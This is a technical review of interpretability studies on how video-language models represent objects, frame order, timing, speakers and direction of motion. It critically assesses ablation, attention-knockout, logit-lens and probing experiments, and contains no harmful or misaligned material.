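In the video-trained LLaVA-NeXT, information about an object's category seems at least as concentrated in the object's own tokens as it was with photographs. Overwriting those tokens made the model lose 83% of its open answers, compared with 33% for LLaVA-1.5 in the experiment by Neo and colleagues. Also overwriting a one-token border around the object raised the losses to 88% and 87%. The border probably matters less for LLaVA-NeXT because the objects are larger, so it adds only about a third more tokens.

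The results for OneVision are less clear. Its video-trained variant kept half of its answers even when the team overwrote a two-token border as well. Some of the information may have spread further across the frame, or the answers may have been predictable from the rest of the scene despite the filter. The image-trained variant lost about 15% of its answers whether the team overwrote 13 register tokens or 900 random ones. This suggests that replacing any tokens makes its answers unstable, so the first 15 points of loss probably have little to do with the object.

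The experiment supports the claim that the model holds the category in and around the object within each frame. It doesn't show how many intact frames the model needs, because none of the conditions overwrites the object in only one frame.

The team also repeated the ablation on two 34-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-NeXT and concluded that the results generalise. For open questions, overwriting the object tokens again did the most damage. But the yes/no results for the video-trained version look more like a fault in the test than evidence about where the object is held. Overwriting 13 register tokens left 1.8% of answers correct, fewer than the 12% left after overwriting 304 object tokens, and overwriting random tokens left about 30% correct whether there were 100 or 900 of them.

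A separate experiment on the 7-billion-parameter models blocked the last position from attending to the object and a one-token border around it in every layer. Accuracy fell by 35% in the image-trained LLaVA-NeXT and 38% in the video-trained version, close to the 33% loss in LLaVA-1.5. As with images, most answers about a video therefore don't need the direct route from the object to the last position.

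Blocking everything except the object reduced performance by 97% to 99%, which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues take as evidence that the model must first process the wider scene. But they describe the blocked set as all tokens except the object. If that includes the question, the model would fail simply because it had no access to the question. In LLaVA-1.5, blocking only the visual tokens outside the object and its border reduced performance by 18%.

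### Replacing the object with its name

The team then replaced the object tokens with the language model's input vector for the object's name, so that every patch of a towel became the word "towel". Accuracy on open questions rose from 17.3% after ablation to 82.9%. Using a wrong name lowered performance. They conclude that the model's reasoning relies on a language-like representation of the object.

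The recovery shows that the model can use a word at those positions, but the task makes this easy. The question is which object the person threw, the prompt supplies the start of the answer ("The object is"), and the input now contains the right word many times, so the model may just copy it. Placing the same words at random visual positions would show whether their location matters. If accuracy recovered just as well, the experiment would provide little evidence about how the model normally represents a towel.

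Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attribute the missing 17% to visual details that a name leaves out. It could also come from the unusual input, since word vectors have much smaller norms than visual tokens.

### Reading objects and actions by layer

To follow the category through the layers, the team applied the logit lens to the object tokens and measured how many had the right word ranked first, as well as its average probability. Both measures stayed low in the early layers and rose sharply in the middle-to-late ones, for actions as well as objects. In the 34-billion-parameter models, the rise began around layer 40.

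This matches the late peak that Neo and colleagues found in photographs. As with photographs, low values in the early layers don't mean the category is missing, because the ablation showed that the object tokens carry it at the input.

Kim and colleagues report different timing in a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT that they trained on video. Words for things in the scene began to appear in very early layers, while words about time appeared only from the middle layers onward. They counted keywords across all video tokens and normalised the counts, so their curves can rise early even if few tokens decode to a keyword. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used a stricter test, which required the right word at the object's own tokens.

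Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also tracked one patch through a clip of a person standing up. Words related to "sitting" persisted after the person had started to rise, then gave way to words related to "standing". They interpret this as a frame-by-frame description that lags behind events. The lag could also arise because later frames draw on earlier ones through attention, or because a half-risen person still looks seated. One example isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

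### Reordered frames and amplified heads

Changing the order of the frames tests whether the models' answers depend on time. The test includes only questions the models had answered correctly, so accuracy with the original order is 100%.

| Change to the frames | OneVision, single-image version | OneVision, final version | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring frames swapped | 97.4 | 97.0 | 89.6 |
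| All frames shuffled | 82.4 | 79.3 | 89.1 |
| Order reversed | 53.6 | 54.4 | 79.4 |

None of these changes would affect a model that pooled the frames without regard to order. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues therefore describe the models as accumulating evidence with a bias towards recent frames. But reversal can change the correct answer. If a person takes a towel from a shelf, the reversed clip shows the person putting it there. As Rahman points out, accuracy against the original answers could drop because the model follows the reversed events or because the reversal has merely disrupted it. The accuracy figures also don't show at which layers order matters.

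Finally, the team looked for attention heads that combine frames. They selected heads that gave enough attention to the video and spread it widely over time. If $p_t$ is the share of a head's video attention that goes to frame $t$, the effective number of frames is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_t p_t^{2}}$$

A head that divides its attention equally among four frames scores 1/(4 × 0.25²) = 4. Amplifying the outputs of the selected heads in layers 20–25 raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on TempCompass from 73.6% to 76.0% with 16 frames, and from 74.6% to 75.4% with 32. The video-trained OneVision gained less than one point at best, and amplifying the later layers of the image-trained OneVision mostly made it worse.

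This modestly supports the claim that late layers combine evidence across frames, because the team tried six groups of layers and the best group differed between models. The selection also relies on attention weights, and a head that attends to an uninformative sink token in every frame would spread its attention just as widely as a head that compares the frames.

### A strike, a gutter ball and one label

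A video model may also represent more about an event than its answer shows. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (Chereddy, 2026) studies ViViT, a 12-layer transformer that classifies clips by human action. ViViT has no language model and predicts the label from its class token.

Chereddy compared two ten-second clips, one of a strike and one of a ball rolling into the gutter. ViViT labelled both as bowling, with scores of 17.0 and 16.5, and the next-best labels scored 9.0 and 6.4. Chereddy subtracted the gutter clip's internal vectors from the strike clip's. The length of the difference rose from about 75 at layer 5 to over 250 at the last layer, which Chereddy interprets as the model building up a representation of success or failure. But the vectors may also grow with depth, which would increase the difference even if its relative size stayed the same.

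A linear probe separated the two clips with 100% accuracy from layer 0. Chereddy rightly treats this as a failed experiment, since with only one clip of each kind, a probe can separate them by a difference in the background.

Chereddy next zeroed the 10% of tokens (313) that contributed most to the label "bowling". The score for bowling fell by only 0.34 for the strike and 0.02 for the gutter ball. The label therefore doesn't depend on those tokens, but this test didn't measure whether the difference between the two outcomes remained.

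Patching was harder than usual because both clips have the same label, so there was no change of answer to measure. Chereddy copied the output of one attention or feed-forward block from the strike run into the gutter run and measured the effect on the last layer's vectors:

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{\lVert\Delta_{\text{patch}}\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_{\text{strike}}\rVert}\cdot \operatorname{sign}(\Delta_{\text{patch}}\cdot\Delta_{\text{strike}})\times 100$$

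Here $\Delta_{\text{strike}}$ is the original difference between the runs, and $\Delta_{\text{patch}}$ is the change the patch causes in the gutter run. Attention blocks scored 38% to 54% and feed-forward blocks 42% to 60%. Chereddy concludes that attention gathers evidence and the feed-forward blocks compose it into the concept of an outcome.

The formula compares lengths and uses direction only for the sign. If the original difference is (10, 0) and the patch causes a change of (1, 5), recovery is √26/10 ≈ 51%, although the patch has moved the vector only 10% of the way towards the strike. A high score may therefore reflect a large change that is mostly in another direction. The margins are also small, with the feed-forward block leading by two points at layer 7 and attention leading by four at layer 10.

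The study shows that ViViT's vectors differ between two clips that it labels the same. One pair of clips isn't enough to show that this difference reflects the outcome, and Chereddy acknowledges that the circuit may depend on features such as background textures. A control could compare two strikes on different lanes. If their vectors differed as much as those of the strike and the gutter ball, the measured difference would be poor evidence that the model represents success. With many clips, a researcher could also train a probe on some lanes and test it on others.

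## How does information pass between frames?

When a Video-LLM's encoder processes each frame separately, each visual token enters the language model with no information about other frames. Even an encoder that merges adjacent frames, like the one examined in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026), can't compare a ball at the left edge in frame 0 with the same ball near the right edge in frame 7, so the language model has to make that comparison.

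A model could compute which way a ball is moving at either its visual tokens or its text tokens. The visual tokens of a later frame can attend to those of an earlier one (cross-frame attention), so a token in frame 7 might come to hold "moved right". Or the frames could stay separate, and a text token, which can attend to all of them, could combine the ball's positions to get the direction. Knockout studies have produced conflicting results on how much cross-frame attention matters.

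### Cutting the frames off from one another

Kim and colleagues started with LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model trained on images, and trained its projector and language model further on 874,000 video examples. They compared the video-tuned model with the original, using questions from five tasks in TVBench, a multiple-choice benchmark designed to discourage answers based on a single frame. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly, and blocked visual tokens from attending to earlier frames in nine layers at a time.

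Blocking cross-frame attention in the early-to-middle layers lowered the probability of the video-tuned model's answer in all five tasks but mostly didn't affect the image model. The team concludes that video training creates the dependence on this attention. This is plausible, but the image model's correct answers may include more lucky guesses. With two options, a guess is right half the time, so keeping only correct answers doesn't remove all the guesses.

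The team also blocked cross-frame attention throughout the first half of the video-tuned model (layers 1–16) and, separately, throughout the second half. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost. Accuracy starts at 100% because of the selection, so guessing at random would lose 50 points with two options or 75 with four. The last column divides the first-half loss by this guessing loss.

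| Task | Options | Lost, first half | Lost, second half | First-half loss as share of fall to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite actions (putting a jacket on or taking it off) | 2 | 24.1 | 0.5 | 48% |
| Which action came first | 2 | 20.2 | 0.7 | 40% |
| Order of two scenes | 2 | 18.0 | 0.8 | 36% |
| Direction of a moving object | 4 | 44.8 | 1.7 | 60% |
| Number of moving objects | 4 | 60.8 | 1.2 | 81% |

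Counting depends on cross-frame attention more than three times as much as scene order does when measured by raw losses, and a little over twice as much after allowing for the number of options. Counting may suffer most because its questions ask how many objects are moving at a given time, and a single frame doesn't show which objects are moving.

With cross-frame attention blocked, the model described a person standing up as sitting down, and a sphere moving right as moving left. A model that had only lost the information about motion would also sometimes give the opposite answer.

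The size of the effect varies between models. On the opposite-actions task, blocking cross-frame attention in the first five layers lowered the answer's probability by about 4% in the video-tuned LLaVA-NeXT-7B and by 65% in VideoLLaMA3-7B.

### From the frames to the options

After the frames have exchanged information, visual information takes a route similar to the one in image models. It moves to the question in the early-to-middle layers and from there to the last position in the middle-to-late layers. In the 13-billion-parameter version, which has 40 layers, blocking the first step had the largest effect in layers 11–15, and blocking the second had the largest effect in layers 21–25. Each lowered the answer's probability by nearly 30% on the opposite-actions task. In the 7-billion version, the correct option's probability at the last position starts to rise sharply around layer 20, just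 as the transfer to the question ends.

*Before It Fades* (2026) reports similar timing from a different experiment, which compares a model's internal vectors for a video played forwards and backwards. The text is identical in both runs, so any difference at the text positions must have come from the video. The difference grew through the layers and, at the last token, peaked at layer 20. Part of it might arise even if the model had not identified what happened, because a text token that simply gave more weight to the latest frames would also differ between the runs.

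Kim and colleagues then divided the question into the correct option, the wrong option and the remaining text. The last position took most of its information from the words of the correct option and very little directly from the remaining text. Blocking the wrong option raised the probability of the correct one, probably because the two options were competing.

For questions about actions and scenes, information reached the correct option mostly straight from the visual tokens, while for questions about direction and counting, it went through the rest of the question first. Direction and counting questions, like many questions about images, name an object, such as "the gray cube", and the object's features can collect at those words.

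Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *From Vision to Language*, also found that visual information enters mainly at the answer options. They gave Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision two Italian sentences about each video, one true and one slightly altered, and blocked different parts of the prompt from attending to the video in every layer. Nouns were generally important, and verbs mattered more when the sentences differed in the order of events. But the results for order are hard to interpret because the models gave the true sentence a higher probability only 43–44% of the time, which is worse than guessing. When the models answered "A" or "B" instead, they were right 73–77% of the time.

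When the question has no answer options, the last position collects the visual information directly. As the response gets longer, the words the model has already written take over some of this role. Kim and colleagues give the example of a boy who "swings a bat and runs". To produce later verbs, the model relied more on the verbs it had already written and less on direct attention to the video or the question.

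*Do VLMs Need to Keep Looking at Long Videos?* (2026) describes a similar shift in a newer type of model. When the model answered immediately, without writing anything first, blocking the question and instructions from attending to the video lowered its score from 0.58 to 0.33. After it had written notes, it attended to the video less. This model also has a recurrent state, a running summary that passes from token to token without attention, so attention knockout alone can't block every route that information could take.

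### What the frames exchange

According to Shi and colleagues, information about time in Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision builds up through cross-frame attention and collects in the final frame before passing to the question tokens. Under a causal mask, the final frame is the only one whose tokens can attend to every other frame, which makes it a natural place for information to collect. LLaVA-1.5, by contrast, could name an object without the last row of visual tokens attending to the rest of the picture. The tasks may explain the difference, since naming an object requires no comparison. The question tokens may also draw on the final frame partly because it shows how an event ended.

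The logit lens results from Kim and colleagues give some indication of what the visual tokens hold as the frames interact. Words for things appeared in those tokens before words about time, which appeared mainly at tokens that didn't already decode to the name of an object.

Some of the "words about time" are not clearly about time. The list includes "sit", "hold", "on" and "up", and a single frame can show that someone is sitting. The order may therefore reflect a difference between nouns and other words more than a comparison of frames. Repeating the test with cross-frame attention blocked would help distinguish these explanations, because words that depend on several frames should then disappear.

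Kim and colleagues compared attention maps with and without cross-frame attention. In one clip, the word "begins" normally attended to a blue sphere at the start, and "ends" attended to the objects present at the end. When the team blocked cross-frame attention, both words attended instead to visual tokens close to the question in the sequence. Several other examples showed a similar loss of focus. This is better evidence than an ordinary attention map because it shows the effect of an intervention, but it rests on selected examples.

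### Where wrong answers begin

The team also traced the model's mistakes in the opposite-actions and direction tasks. The wrong option reached the last position by much the same route as the correct option does when the model answers correctly. This suggests that the later stages worked and the error arose earlier, while the model was building its description of the video.

In some failures, blocking cross-frame attention made the wrong option less likely, so the exchange between frames had apparently misled the model. In others, blocking it made the wrong option more likely. The team attributes this second group to static bias, meaning the model relied on how individual frames looked.

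The evidence for two separate kinds of failure is fairly weak. Blocking cross-frame attention will usually either raise or lower the probability of the wrong answer, so sorting failures by the direction of the change would produce two groups whatever the causes were. If the probability rises, cross-frame attention had been lowering it, but not enough to prevent the mistake. Static bias may have caused the mistake, but the change in probability doesn't establish that.

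### How many connections are enough?

Knockout shows which connections a model needs. To test whether they are also sufficient, Kim and colleagues kept them and removed most of the others. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT, they kept cross-frame attention in layers 6–15, attention from the question to the video in layers 6–20, and attention from the last position to the question in layers 16–25. They blocked direct attention from the last position to the video in every layer. As a control, they removed the same number of connections at random.

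The scores below are percentages of correct answers, in the order full attention / chosen connections / random removal.

| Model | Connections kept | TVBench | TOMATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, video-tuned | 42% | 51.5 / 51.2 / 40.1 | 30.2 / 29.2 / 23.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B, video-tuned | 44% | 55.1 / 54.6 / 41.5 | 27.2 / 27.4 / 23.8 |
| Mini-InternVL-4B, video-tuned | 40% | 56.0 / 56.0 / 41.0 | 32.2 / 31.2 / 25.9 |
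| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 58% | 55.2 / 57.2 / 22.2 | 28.0 / 28.7 / 13.9 |

The paper gives 37% for the 13-billion-parameter model, but its own counts (14.3 million of 32.2 million connections) give 44%. The error may be in the count, because the team kept almost the same layers as in the 7-billion-parameter model, which retains only 10.8 million connections.

TOMATO, another benchmark of reasoning about time, is a fairer test than TVBench because the team chose the layers using knockout results on TVBench's opposite-actions task. With the chosen connections, the models lose at most one point on TOMATO. But their scores had little room to fall, since even removing connections at random lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score by only about seven points.

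Most of the saving comes from removing cross-frame attention. Eight frames of 144 tokens form 28 pairs, with 144 × 144 connections in each pair, or about 581,000 per layer. Over 32 layers, that makes 18.6 million of the 25.7 million connections in the 7-billion-parameter model. Of the 14.9 million connections removed, 12.8 million are cross-frame connections in the 22 layers outside layers 6–15. The main result is therefore that the model can do without cross-frame attention in about two-thirds of its layers.

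Random removal is a fairly easy control to beat because it damages every part of the computation, including the connections that let the question's words attend to one another. A stricter control would keep the same kinds of connection but in the wrong layers.

### Why another study finds cross-frame attention nearly unnecessary

Gou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on How Video-LLMs Answer Video Questions*, tested four 7-billion-parameter models, with 32 frames from each video. They blocked three kinds of attention separately:

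- Language-to-video knockout stops the text tokens from attending to the video.
- Temporal knockout stops visual tokens from attending to other frames.
- Spatial knockout stops visual tokens from attending to others in the same frame.

When the team applied each knockout to every layer, the temporal and spatial knockouts barely lowered accuracy on three general video benchmarks, but the language-to-video knockout lowered it a great deal. Gou and colleagues conclude that the models handle space and time mainly by passing information from the video to the text, and much less through attention among the visual tokens.

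The large loss from language-to-video knockout doesn't show where the model compares frames. That knockout cuts the answer off from the whole video, including anything cross-frame attention has already computed. If the tokens in the last frame encoded "moved right", the text would still have to attend to them. The result that conflicts with Kim and colleagues is the small loss from temporal knockout.

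The number of layers blocked can't explain the difference, because Gou and colleagues blocked all of them and still found a smaller effect. The choice of models probably isn't the whole explanation either, because Shi and colleagues report the cross-frame route in LLaVA-OneVision, which Gou and colleagues also tested.

The questions are a more likely cause. Without the video, the models kept 48% to 70% of their normal scores. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and would get 36 of those right without the video. If a quarter of the other 24 require a comparison between frames, temporal knockout can affect only six answers, and the model would still get some of those right by guessing. The TVBench experiment starts with questions the model answered correctly, nearly all of them about change, so the same damage is much easier to detect.

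Kim and colleagues found a similar contrast within Video-MME, one of the benchmarks Gou and colleagues used. Blocking cross-frame attention consistently harmed answers about actions but had a much smaller average effect on answers about spatial perception.

MVBench, another of the three, is harder to explain this way because its 20 tasks are supposed to depend on time. Some of its questions may be answerable from a single frame. The text positions may also compare frames themselves, especially when they have 32 to draw on. The TVBench results are compatible with this, since 76% to 82% of the two-option answers survived the loss of cross-frame attention in the first half of the layers, although guesses account for some of them. Running temporal knockout on the same four models with the TVBench tasks would show how much of the disagreement comes from the questions.

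The studies agree more closely about which layers matter. Gou and colleagues found that blocking the text from attending to the video after the first 60% of the layers had little effect. To save computation, they removed cross-frame attention from layers 1–8 of LLaVA-Video and dropped the visual tokens after layer 18. This reduced attention computation to 37.1% of the original, while accuracy fell from 61.1% to 60.8% on MVBench and from 62.4% to 60.0% on Video-MME. The layers that kept cross-frame attention, 9–18, overlap considerably with those that Kim and colleagues found useful.

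### Video with sound

*From Senses to Decisions* (Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues, 2026) traced the same route in models that also process sound. The main experiments used the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni and multiple-choice questions about people speaking. Cross-frame attention mattered in the early-to-middle layers for almost every task, including some about sound. To say which speaker is quietest, for example, the model must match a voice to a description such as "the man with glasses".

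Blocking attention between different stretches of audio had little effect. The team suggests that the audio encoder has already combined information over time, whereas the language model still has to do this for the visual tokens. Information from the sound and video then passed to the question tokens, and from there to the last position.

Attention from the last position to the video rose sharply again at layer 31, mostly towards attention sinks. Blocking it from that layer onwards left accuracy unchanged at 42.24%, so the late rise is poor evidence that the model is still extracting information from the video.

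Information took a different route when the input mixed several separate images and audio clips with text. In one common arrangement, the model received four candidates, then the question, then a reference item to match, and finally the option letters. The candidates and the question passed information to the reference item, and the candidates also passed it separately to the option letters. The last position drew on both the reference item and the option letters. The question's role in ordinary video may therefore depend partly on its place in the sequence.

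## Does the model register when things happened and which way they moved?

To determine whether a cup appeared before a bowl, a Video-LLM has to attach a time to each object, and to determine which way a ball rolled, it has to compare the ball's positions at different times. Researchers have found signs of both kinds of information inside these models, even in some that answer such questions badly.

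### Times attached to the words for objects

Kang and colleagues found that VLMs add an object's location (the spatial ID) to the word that names it. They also looked for a similar code for time, using LLaVA-Video as their main video model.

The team first repeated its mirror-swapping experiment on clips from the scene questions in MVBench, using reversed frames instead of mirrored photographs. As with photographs, the object words mattered mainly in the middle layers. The results were noisier than for images, which the team attributes to LLaVA-Video following the requested answer format less reliably. If reversing a clip barely changes the model's answer, the belief-shift score may also add noise, as it did in the colour-change control for photographs.

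The team extracted the temporal IDs from eight-frame videos they made with five pairs of computer-generated objects, varying when each object appeared. They calculated the IDs as they had for space, using times instead of grid cells. Along the resulting axis from early to late, the model's vector for "before" was closer to the early frames than its vector for "after" was. Adding a late ID to an object word in questions about real MVBench videos pushed the answer towards "after", and adding an early one pushed it towards "before".

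The video evidence is thinner than the evidence for spatial IDs. For images, the team used 86,400 pictures to extract the IDs and counted reversed answers in 11 models. For video, they used 61 arrangements of the five pairs, or about 300 clips if every pair went through every arrangement. They plot the shift in probability for LLaVA-Video but don't count reversed answers, which matters because even random vectors reversed many of the answers about images.

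Kang and colleagues also extracted temporal IDs from VideoLLaMA3 and Qwen2.5-VL. Across the models, the IDs for the last frame or frames tended to lie far from the rest. The team suggests this is because many training questions, such as whether a person left the room, depend mostly on the last frame. If so, the IDs may distinguish the end of a video from earlier frames better than they distinguish frame 2 from frame 3.

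Qwen2.5-VL receives explicit position numbers for time, while the other two models receive a text description of the clip's length and number of frames. The team concludes that temporal IDs can arise without explicit position encoding. "Without explicit time numbers" would be safer, since the other two models still receive the frames in order.

### From a voice to a speaker

A model that processes sound as well as video can use time to connect the two. In *Who Says What*, Jung, Jang and Chung (2026) studied four such models using videos in which four animals, one in each corner, each say the name of a country. In one video, the rabbit at the bottom right says "Egypt", then the panda at the top left says "Mexico", the monkey at the bottom left says "Canada", and the tiger at the top right says "Japan". The model has to complete the sentence "Japan is said by the".

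Jung and colleagues propose that the model does this in three steps.

1. At the word "Japan", it retrieves a time marker, "fourth".
2. At the last token of the prompt, it converts the time marker into a position marker, "top right".
3. It retrieves the features of whatever is at the top right and answers "tiger".

When the prompt names the animal and asks for the country, the model should retrieve the position marker first and the time marker second.

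To test the first step, the team made a second video in which the two animals swap turns. For example, the tiger might now say "Japan" first and the rabbit "Egypt" last. The correct answer is still "tiger". The team copied the attention output at the word "Japan" from the run on the second video into the run on the first, in a quarter of the layers at a time. The answer should stay the same if the copied vector contains "tiger", but change to "rabbit" if it contains "first", because the later layers would then retrieve the animal that spoke first in the original video. "Rabbit" is the wrong answer for both videos, so a shift towards it is good evidence for a time marker.

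The score for a patch is the change in the gap between the two answers:

$$s = (r_{\text{patched}} - t_{\text{patched}}) - (r_{\text{original}} - t_{\text{original}})$$

Here $r$ and $t$ are the model's output scores for "rabbit" and "tiger". If they are 2 and 8 before the patch and 5 and 6 after it, then $s = -1 - (-6) = 5$. The model would still answer "tiger", so a high $s$ means that the patch moved the model towards the expected answer, but not necessarily that the answer changed.

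Averaged over 960 samples, changing the time had the largest effect at the word "Japan", in the middle-to-late layers. At the last token, changing the animals' positions mattered most in late layers, and replacing the animal mattered most in the deepest layers. This order fits the three steps, and the other models gave broadly similar results.

The time marker is less distinct when the prompt names the animal. The team also correlated the similarities between the model's vectors with those expected if the vectors encoded only time, only position or only content. With five speakers and a country in the prompt, the correlation at the country's name peaked at 0.52 for time and 0.07 for position. With an animal in the prompt, the peaks at the last token were 0.34 for time and 0.32 for position, although time should dominate there. With six speakers, the peak was higher for position (0.32) than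 for time (0.26).

These experiments also required a lot of help in the prompt. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter video-SALMONN2+ was right 27.0% of the time, about chance for four animals. When the prompt supplied the other three pairs of animal and country, accuracy rose to 99.2%, but the model could then answer correctly by naming the animal that the prompt left out. Removing the sound and video lowered accuracy to 1.0%. This doesn't rule out the shortcut, because the model then had no input showing which animal was missing. The patching test is better evidence against it, because the prompt already mentions the rabbit and elimination would therefore not favour "rabbit".

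To find out why the model fails without help, Jung and colleagues averaged the outputs of ten attention heads over successful runs and inserted the averages into runs without the extra pairs. Correcting the first marker had little effect, while correcting the second raised accuracy from 27.0% to 51.0%. Correcting the second marker would hide a mistake in the first, so the rise alone doesn't show which marker was wrong. Together, the two results suggest that the model often identifies when "Japan" was said but not who was speaking.

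If the model has trouble linking voices to the people speaking, marking the speaker in the video should help. On AVSpeaker, a benchmark of real conversations, drawing a red box around whoever was speaking raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni only from 44.9% to 45.6%. Brief training on videos with boxes raised it to 48.8%, compared with 46.9% for training without them. Linking voices to speakers seems to be one of several difficulties in real conversations, although the model may also make poor use of the boxes.

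### Left, right, up or down

A single frame can give an object a time marker, but its direction of movement depends on at least two frames. *Which Way Did It Move?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested direction with eight-frame videos of a single object moving in a straight line. Each set had 1,500 videos for each of the four directions, and the answer options came in random order. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

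| Model | Simple shape, artificial background (%) | Photographed object, real background (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 27.6 | 25.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 28.3 | 29.3 |
| InternVL-2.5-4B | 31.9 | 31.4 |
| LLaVA-Video-72B | 36.5 | 29.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.1 | 30.2 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 56.4 | 48.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.1 | 50.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 66.6 | 41.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 69.5 | 51.1 |

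Lee and colleagues call the failure "directional motion blindness". They say most models are near chance and that biases in the models' answers largely explain the better scores. This describes the LLaVA models fairly but is too strong for the whole group. Of the 17 models tested, nine scored below 37% with simple shapes, and the other eight between 42% and 70%.

A bias towards one answer can't raise the average, because a model that always answers "left" would score 25%. A model that could tell horizontal from vertical movement, but not which way the object moved along that line, would score 50%, which might explain the scores in the middle of the table. The two highest scores require some information about which way the object moved along the line.

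### What the probes establish

Lee and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the direction of motion from LLaVA-Video-7B's internal vectors. The probes were right 99.8% of the time on the encoder's output and 96.5% on the projector's. Inside the language model, they averaged 98.1% on the visual tokens and 95.3% on the last token. The model's own answers were right only 27.6% of the time. The team concludes that the model carries the direction but doesn't connect it to the right option, a failure they call the "direction binding gap".

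The encoder result doesn't show that the model has worked out a direction. LLaVA-Video's encoder processes each frame separately, so none of its vectors can represent movement between frames. The probe, however, receives the vectors from all the frames. If $x_t$ is the object's horizontal position in frame $t$, the probe can use

$$s_{\text{right}} = x_8 - x_1 \qquad s_{\text{left}} = x_1 - x_8$$

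If the object moves from column 2 to column 9, the score for "right" is 9 − 2 = 7 and the score for "left" is −7. A linear probe can learn this subtraction from labelled examples. Its 99.8% accuracy therefore shows that the encoder records where the object is in each frame, which is enough to calculate the direction. The same applies to the projector.

Probing the last token gives stronger evidence, because the probe receives a single vector, so the language model must already have combined information from different frames. But the vector might still hold "started on the left" and "ended on the right" as separate facts, leaving the probe to compare them.

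Lee and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the last token to see which option letter it favoured. The accuracy of these letters stayed near chance at every layer, so the direction was not in a form that the output matrix could turn into the right letter. Models failed in the same way when they answered in their own words, so the problem isn't confined to matching directions with letters. Drawing a grid on the video or asking the model to reason step by step raised accuracy to 34.7% at best.

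A simpler explanation is that the model had too little training on direction. The team estimates that at most 0.91% of the examples in LLaVA-Video's training data require knowing the direction of movement. The model may never have learned to compare the positions it records, and it would then have no complete direction signal to connect to an answer.

### How far training transfers

The team next trained LLaVA-Video-7B's projector and a small set of added weights in its language model on 100,000 synthetic videos of simple shapes, leaving the encoder unchanged. On new videos of the same kind, accuracy rose to 99.7%, and the logit lens became almost as accurate as the probe in the final layers. This confirms that the encoder's output contained enough information for the task. It doesn't settle whether training connected an existing direction signal to the answer or taught the language model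 to compute a new one. One could test this by adding direction vectors from the model before this training to the trained model's last token and seeing whether the answer changes.

The table shows how far the improvement carried over to other videos. The last column adds a training method called DeltaDirect. The rows for the two real-video datasets, Something-Something and KTH, use two-option questions.

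| Test videos | Guessing (%) | Before training (%) | After training (%) | With DeltaDirect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shape, artificial background | 25 | 27.6 | 99.7 | 99.6 |
| Photographed object, artificial background | 25 | 23.4 | 81.1 | 85.5 |
| Simple shape, real background | 25 | 26.9 | 75.3 | 86.1 |
| Photographed object, real background | 25 | 25.8 | 61.0 | 72.5 |
| Something-Something | 50 | 52.2 | 72.0 | 80.7 |
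| KTH | 50 | 50.3 | 67.9 | 74.6 |
| TOMATO | 19 | 26.8 | 35.8 | 38.1 |

The transfer is substantial, especially to real videos of people walking or pushing things. But the model still gets many of the harder synthetic videos wrong, even though they show only one object moving in a straight line.

To explain the drop, Lee and colleagues calculated a vector for each direction $d$ in each set of videos $A$:

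$$v_{d,A} = \text{mean}(h \mid d, A) - \text{mean}(h \mid A)$$

Here $h$ is the last token's vector at a given layer. After training, the vectors for the same direction of motion pointed almost the same way in all four synthetic sets, with cosine similarities above 0.9 in late layers. They were shorter for the more complex videos. The team concludes that the model has learned a common code for direction, but that the signal is too weak in complex videos.

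One test strengthened the direction signal to the size it usually has in the simple videos, which raised accuracy by up to 15.5 points. However, the edit strengthened only the vector for the correct direction. This supplied the right answer, so accuracy could have risen even if the model had confused left with right. A fairer test would strengthen the vectors for all four directions equally, without using the labels.

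DeltaDirect strengthens the signal earlier, at the projector. For each pair of neighbouring frames, it averages the change over all $N$ visual tokens and trains a small linear layer to predict the object's movement from the result:

$$\delta_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(F_{t+1}[n] - F_t[n]\right)$$

$F_t[n]$ is visual token $n$ in frame $t$. If a ball's vector moved from one token to another without changing, the average would stay the same and $\delta_t$ would be zero. The model can reduce its error only if the contents of the tokens depend on where the object is. This favors vectors that encode position, which the language model can then use.

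Applying the same kind of training to the last token gave only 27.7% accuracy on the synthetic videos, compared with an average of 79.3% from ordinary training. The extra objective apparently interfered with learning to answer. This is some evidence against the idea that the model only needs a stronger direction signal at the point where it answers.

### Where other visual evidence goes missing

*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* claims more broadly that some visual information is never encoded, while other information is encoded but then overridden by the model's priors. The paper tests 11 models on the REVEAL benchmark but analyzes the internals of only Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL.

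Probes distinguished videos played forwards from videos played backwards with 73.1% accuracy at the encoder and 67.9% at layer 9 of the language model, but only 51.4% at layer 18, where guessing would give 50%. This drop is the main evidence for REVEAL's inference that expectations about how events normally unfold override the visual evidence in late layers. Consistent with this, the models tend to describe reversed videos as if they were playing forwards. In one example, a candle that visibly rebuilds itself is described as melting.

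Probe accuracy may also have fallen because the information moved to positions the probe doesn't cover, or took a form a linear probe can't use. The experiment could be repeated with events that have no usual direction, such as a ball rolling left or right. If the signal faded just as much, expectations probably aren't the cause. In LLaVA-Video, the direction of a moving object remained readable at the last token through most of the language model, but that is a different model, and the videos were much simpler.

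Camera movement is the main example of information that the team says never gets encoded. A probe distinguished between zooming in, zooming out, panning left and panning right with 39.3% accuracy at the encoder and 32–37% in the language model. Guessing would give 25%. But the probe may be too simple for the task. Detecting a pan across an unfamiliar scene requires matching the contents of one frame with those of another, and a linear probe may be unable to do this even if every frame is well encoded. A probe that multiplies vectors from different frames, like the quadratic probe for objects in still images, would be a better test.

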